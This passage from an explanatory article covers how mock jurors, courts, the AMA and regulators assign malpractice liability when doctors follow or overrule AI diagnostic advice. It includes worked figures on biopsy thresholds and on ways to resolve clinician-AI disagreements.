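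Jurors can reasonably take a flag into account, since it gives the radiologist a reason to look harder. The strength of that reason depends on how often the flags are wrong, and jurors in the earlier experiment blamed the radiologist less when the researchers told them the AI's error rates. In the earlier study of emergency head scans, about three-quarters of the flags that contradicted the radiology report were false alarms. Jurors who knew this would understand why radiologists overrule such flags, but if they heard only a high figure for the software's overall accuracy, they might think the radiologist reckless.

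Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, which tested whether it matters how many times the radiologist reads the scan. The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. In both versions, the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

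If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for that 22-point difference is roughly 11 to 33 points. The effect on a whole jury could be larger. If a court drew 12 jurors at random from people like these, a majority would start out against the radiologist about 95% of the time after one reading and 47% after two.

The researchers did not examine why the extra reading helped the radiologist, but jurors may have seen it as a sign of care. It made no difference to the patient in the story, and there is little evidence that it would help real patients. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists who recorded their own reading first followed wrong ratings almost as often as those who saw the AI's rating first. The extra reading may therefore do more to reduce radiologists' legal risk than to prevent errors. Reading every scan twice also takes time.

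### Doctors who accept or reject a drug dose

An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) included scenarios in which a doctor followed the AI and was wrong. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that 2,000 American adults each read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose of a chemotherapy drug. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario, and participants judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably.

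Two things seemed to improve their judgement of the doctor: giving standard treatment and following the AI. The table shows how these combine.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor's response | Gave standard treatment? | Followed the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Yes | Yes |
| Standard dose | Rejected | No | No |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | Yes | No |

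Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI's recommendation of a standard dose more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors were no safer rejecting it. The table suggests this is because such doctors gained credit for giving standard treatment but lost credit for ignoring the AI. Lawyers had generally assumed that rejecting unusual advice was the safest course.

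Many plausible AI errors recommend standard care, such as antibiotics for pneumonia or a stress test for chest pain. If real jurors think like these participants, a doctor who abandons a correct judgement for a wrong but conventional suggestion is in one of the safer legal positions, although the patient is no better off.

Stremitzer advises doctors to accept standard advice unless they strongly sense that it is wrong, and to accept nonstandard advice when in doubt but reject it if they strongly disagree. He is talking about liability after a patient has been harmed. As a rule for treating patients, "when in doubt, accept" works only if the AI is right in most cases that doctors find doubtful, and it was usually wrong on the disputed head scans.

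None of these scenarios describes a doctor who recorded the correct diagnosis and then abandoned it for the AI's. Jurors might judge that doctor more harshly, because they could see from the record that the doctor had already thought of the right answer.

### What courts have decided

Mock jurors' decisions are a rough guide to what happens in court. They read a short description, usually without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and nobody has to pay damages. Relias Media quotes Stremitzer making a similar point about his own experiment. Bernstein's team used a hypothetical case because most real malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach court can take years.

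*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts reason the same way, a developer could protect itself with a similar contract term, even when doctors have no practical way to check its software's results.

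Other courts may decide otherwise. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was describing AI in general, and the medical cases may turn out differently. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* reports that a Texas appeal court's September 2026 ruling in the TruDi litigation was about access to redacted documents, not liability.

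### How legal risk could change treatment

Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, thinks AI gives radiologists a new reason to practise defensive medicine, which means ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid being sued. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. But a radiologist who follows a false alarm orders another scan or test, which causes the patient worry and discomfort and adds to the medical costs everyone shares.

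Some extra testing is good for patients. Suppose that missing a cancer does *k* times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. For the patient, a biopsy is worth doing when the chance of cancer is above

1 / (1 + *k*)

If a missed cancer is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (*k* = 10), a biopsy is justified when the chance of cancer is above about 9%. Suppose the fear of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer seem twice as bad to the radiologist, so that she acts as if *k* were 20. Her threshold falls to about 5%, and she will order biopsies for AI marks with, say, a 7% chance of being cancer. For every 1,000 such marks, she finds 70 cancers and orders 930 unnecessary biopsies. With *k* at 10, missing those 70 cancers would have done as much harm as 700 unnecessary biopsies, so ordering the biopsies does more harm than good.

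If a mark has a 25% chance of being cancer, the patient needs a biopsy whether or not the radiologist fears a lawsuit. That fear could help a patient whose radiologist would otherwise have dismissed the mark too quickly.

The incentive is different when the radiologist suspects something and the AI has found nothing. She can still order another test with little legal risk. But Bernstein's results suggest that if she drops her suspicion and misses a cancer, jurors will blame her less because the AI missed it too. That could make it easier to drop a correct suspicion, as some of the NHS readers may have done when the software left a cancer unmarked.

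Baird's account is an informed opinion about how radiologists behave. The experiments asked jurors for their views, so they cannot show whether radiologists order more tests to avoid blame. The study of AI-assisted emergency radiologists described earlier gives some reason to doubt that they do. If those radiologists saw the software's results, they accepted very few of its false alarms, so any legal pressure they felt did not make them routinely follow its flags. But the study wasn't designed to test this, and the pressure may be stronger where patients sue more often.

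A better test would compare how often radiologists follow the same software's false alarms before and after a change in malpractice law. Several such changes are under discussion.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants to move some of the liability away from doctors. On 13 October 2026 it released a non-binding framework for AI agents, systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Under the framework, as Kallur describes it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, hospitals and doctors should first establish what the AI does, how well it works, what happens if it fails and what it may do without supervision. They should then assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

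A second document followed on 29 October. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that it divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause commits one party to covering the other's legal losses, so it can shift the cost of a lawsuit to someone who had little to do with the error. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) summarises the AMA's argument that physicians cannot be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when much of the technology's development and use is outside their control.

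In November the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further and called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA also wants to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its advice. The policy would make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. An earlier AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, also assigned liability to whoever mandates the AI. The new policy would require AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Those disclosures could help jurors judge whether a doctor had good reason to overrule a flag.

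The AMA gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor may have no way to check what data it used. It makes sense to hold the developer or hospital responsible in that case because they, unlike the doctor, could have prevented the error. The argument is weaker when the doctor had all the relevant information but still gave up a correct diagnosis.

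Protecting doctors who reject advice would counter the incentive that Baird describes, but it could also leave some patients without compensation. If a radiologist carelessly dismisses a correct flag, the software has worked properly, so the patient has no claim against the developer. If the law also protected the radiologist, the patient would have nobody to sue, except perhaps the hospital. Legislators could avoid this by protecting only doctors who had taken reasonable care, but that would bring back much of the uncertainty the AMA wants to remove.

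A similar problem arises when a doctor reasonably follows wrong advice. An AI that is wrong in one case out of ten is not necessarily defective. Holm and colleagues, who imagined the junior doctor with the chest-pain patient, argue for no-fault compensation, which lets an injured patient receive money without proving that anyone was negligent. It would cover patients harmed whether the doctor followed or rejected the AI, but it would need funding, and regulators might have to find other ways to discourage carelessness.

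### How others want to divide responsibility

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to take responsibility for monitoring their systems, because flaws in an opaque system are hard for users to find. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Neither position addresses who should pay an injured patient.

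Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will be responsible for AI agents. He sees a possible solution in Utah, where the company Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals and has bought malpractice insurance. In Tanner's article, Anderson suggests that more technology companies may accept shared liability, especially for systems that act partly on their own. Shared liability for those systems would not necessarily help a doctor who uses an ordinary advisory system and makes the final decision.

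State medical boards, which license doctors and can discipline them, may be less sympathetic to the AMA. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), leaders of the boards' national federation have argued that physicians should remain accountable for their use of AI. The federation is drafting nonbinding recommendations.

KFF also reports that California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) says the state's new laws will hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI performs at the bedside. The requirement to protect independent judgement might help nurses who feel bound to follow a sepsis alert, but only if their supervisors apply it on the ward.

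### Ways to settle a disagreement

Liability rules mostly determine who pays after a patient has been harmed. Clinicians also need a way to choose a treatment while their disagreement with the AI is unresolved.

One proposal is for doctors to treat the AI's advice like a colleague's second opinion, which they should take seriously but do not have to follow. This costs almost nothing and causes little delay. But it only requires the doctor to think again, and clinicians in the experiments often gave up correct answers even after forming their own opinion first.

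The comparison with a colleague is also imperfect, because a colleague can examine the patient and is accountable for the advice. Bizcommunity's article recommends treating the AI's output as one piece of data and taking complex cases to other doctors. It also suggests using AI mainly to confirm a diagnosis the clinician has already made, which raises the risk that the AI will confirm a wrong diagnosis.

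Another option is to require a further human opinion whenever the clinician and the AI disagree. The earlier example of 1,000 invented yes-or-no cases illustrates what this could achieve if the first doctor's accuracy and switching rates stay the same.

| Who decides when the doctor and the AI disagree | Correct decisions if the AI is right 90% of the time | Correct decisions if the AI is right 97% of the time |
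|---|---|---|
| The doctor, ignoring the AI | 850 | 850 |
| The doctor, after weighing the AI's advice | 905 | 930 |
| The AI | 900 | 970 |
| Another doctor, whose errors are independent | 952 | 970 |
| Another doctor, who shares many of the first doctor's errors | 922 | 935 |

In the fourth row, the other doctor is right 85% of the time, like the first. In the last row, the other doctor supports the AI in only 60% of the cases where the AI is right, and the first doctor in 90% of the cases where the first doctor is right. The last row is probably more realistic, because two doctors with similar training will often find the same cases hard.

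With the less accurate AI, asking a second doctor gives the best results, even if that doctor shares many of the first one's errors. Per 1,000 cases, this requires 220 extra opinions and yields about 17 more correct decisions than the first doctor would make after weighing the AI's advice, or 47 more if the second doctor's errors are independent. With the more accurate AI, asking a second doctor is no better than deferring to the AI and still requires 171 extra opinions.

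Disagreements may be rarer than this in practice. The software and the radiology report disagreed on only about 3% of the emergency head scans, so a department could probably have someone recheck each one. Finding that person quickly would be harder, especially outside regular working hours, when fewer specialists are available. A stroke patient may lose the chance to be treated while the doctors wait for another opinion.

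Hospitals could reduce the harm from delay by deciding in advance what to do while waiting, preferably something easy to reverse. They could also ask the extra doctor to read the case before seeing the first doctor's opinion or the AI's advice, since the same plausible suggestion can mislead that doctor too. None of these measures would catch false confirmation.

The third proposal leaves the decision with the clinician, who records the reasons. A clinician may have information that the AI lacks, such as which risks the patient is willing to take. The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) make the related argument that physicians remain responsible for decisions that fit patients' goals and circumstances, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Asharq Al-Awsat's article adds that doctors can supervise AI only if they have the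 time and authority to review and reject its recommendations.

A *JAMA* viewpoint from August 2026, also described by TechTarget, challenges this. It argues that AI alone is likely to provide better care in cognitive medical work than physicians alone or physicians working with AI, and that the gap will probably widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills. The right-hand column of the table shows how this could happen. A doctor who weighs the more accurate AI's advice makes 40 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone. The viewpoint's authors include the chief executive of an AI health company and a technology investor, who could gain if hospitals accepted the argument.

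In the evidence so far, whether physicians or the AI did better depended on the task. GPT-4 alone slightly outscored the physicians who used it in Everett's trial, but physicians did much better than the AI alone on Sivaraman's complex sepsis cases. A hospital would need results for its own software and patients before deciding whose judgement should prevail.

Written reasons could help provide those results, and a single line takes little time to write. They could also help a doctor defend a decision in court, or give the patient's lawyer evidence that the doctor had considered the right diagnosis and rejected it. Bizcommunity's article first tells clinicians to record why they agreed or disagreed with the AI, but its closing checklist mentions only disagreements. If clinicians have to give reasons only when they reject the AI's advice, following it becomes the easier choice on a busy day.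 Pesapane's one-line notes avoid much of this problem because clinicians write them when they switch to the AI's view as well as when they reject it.
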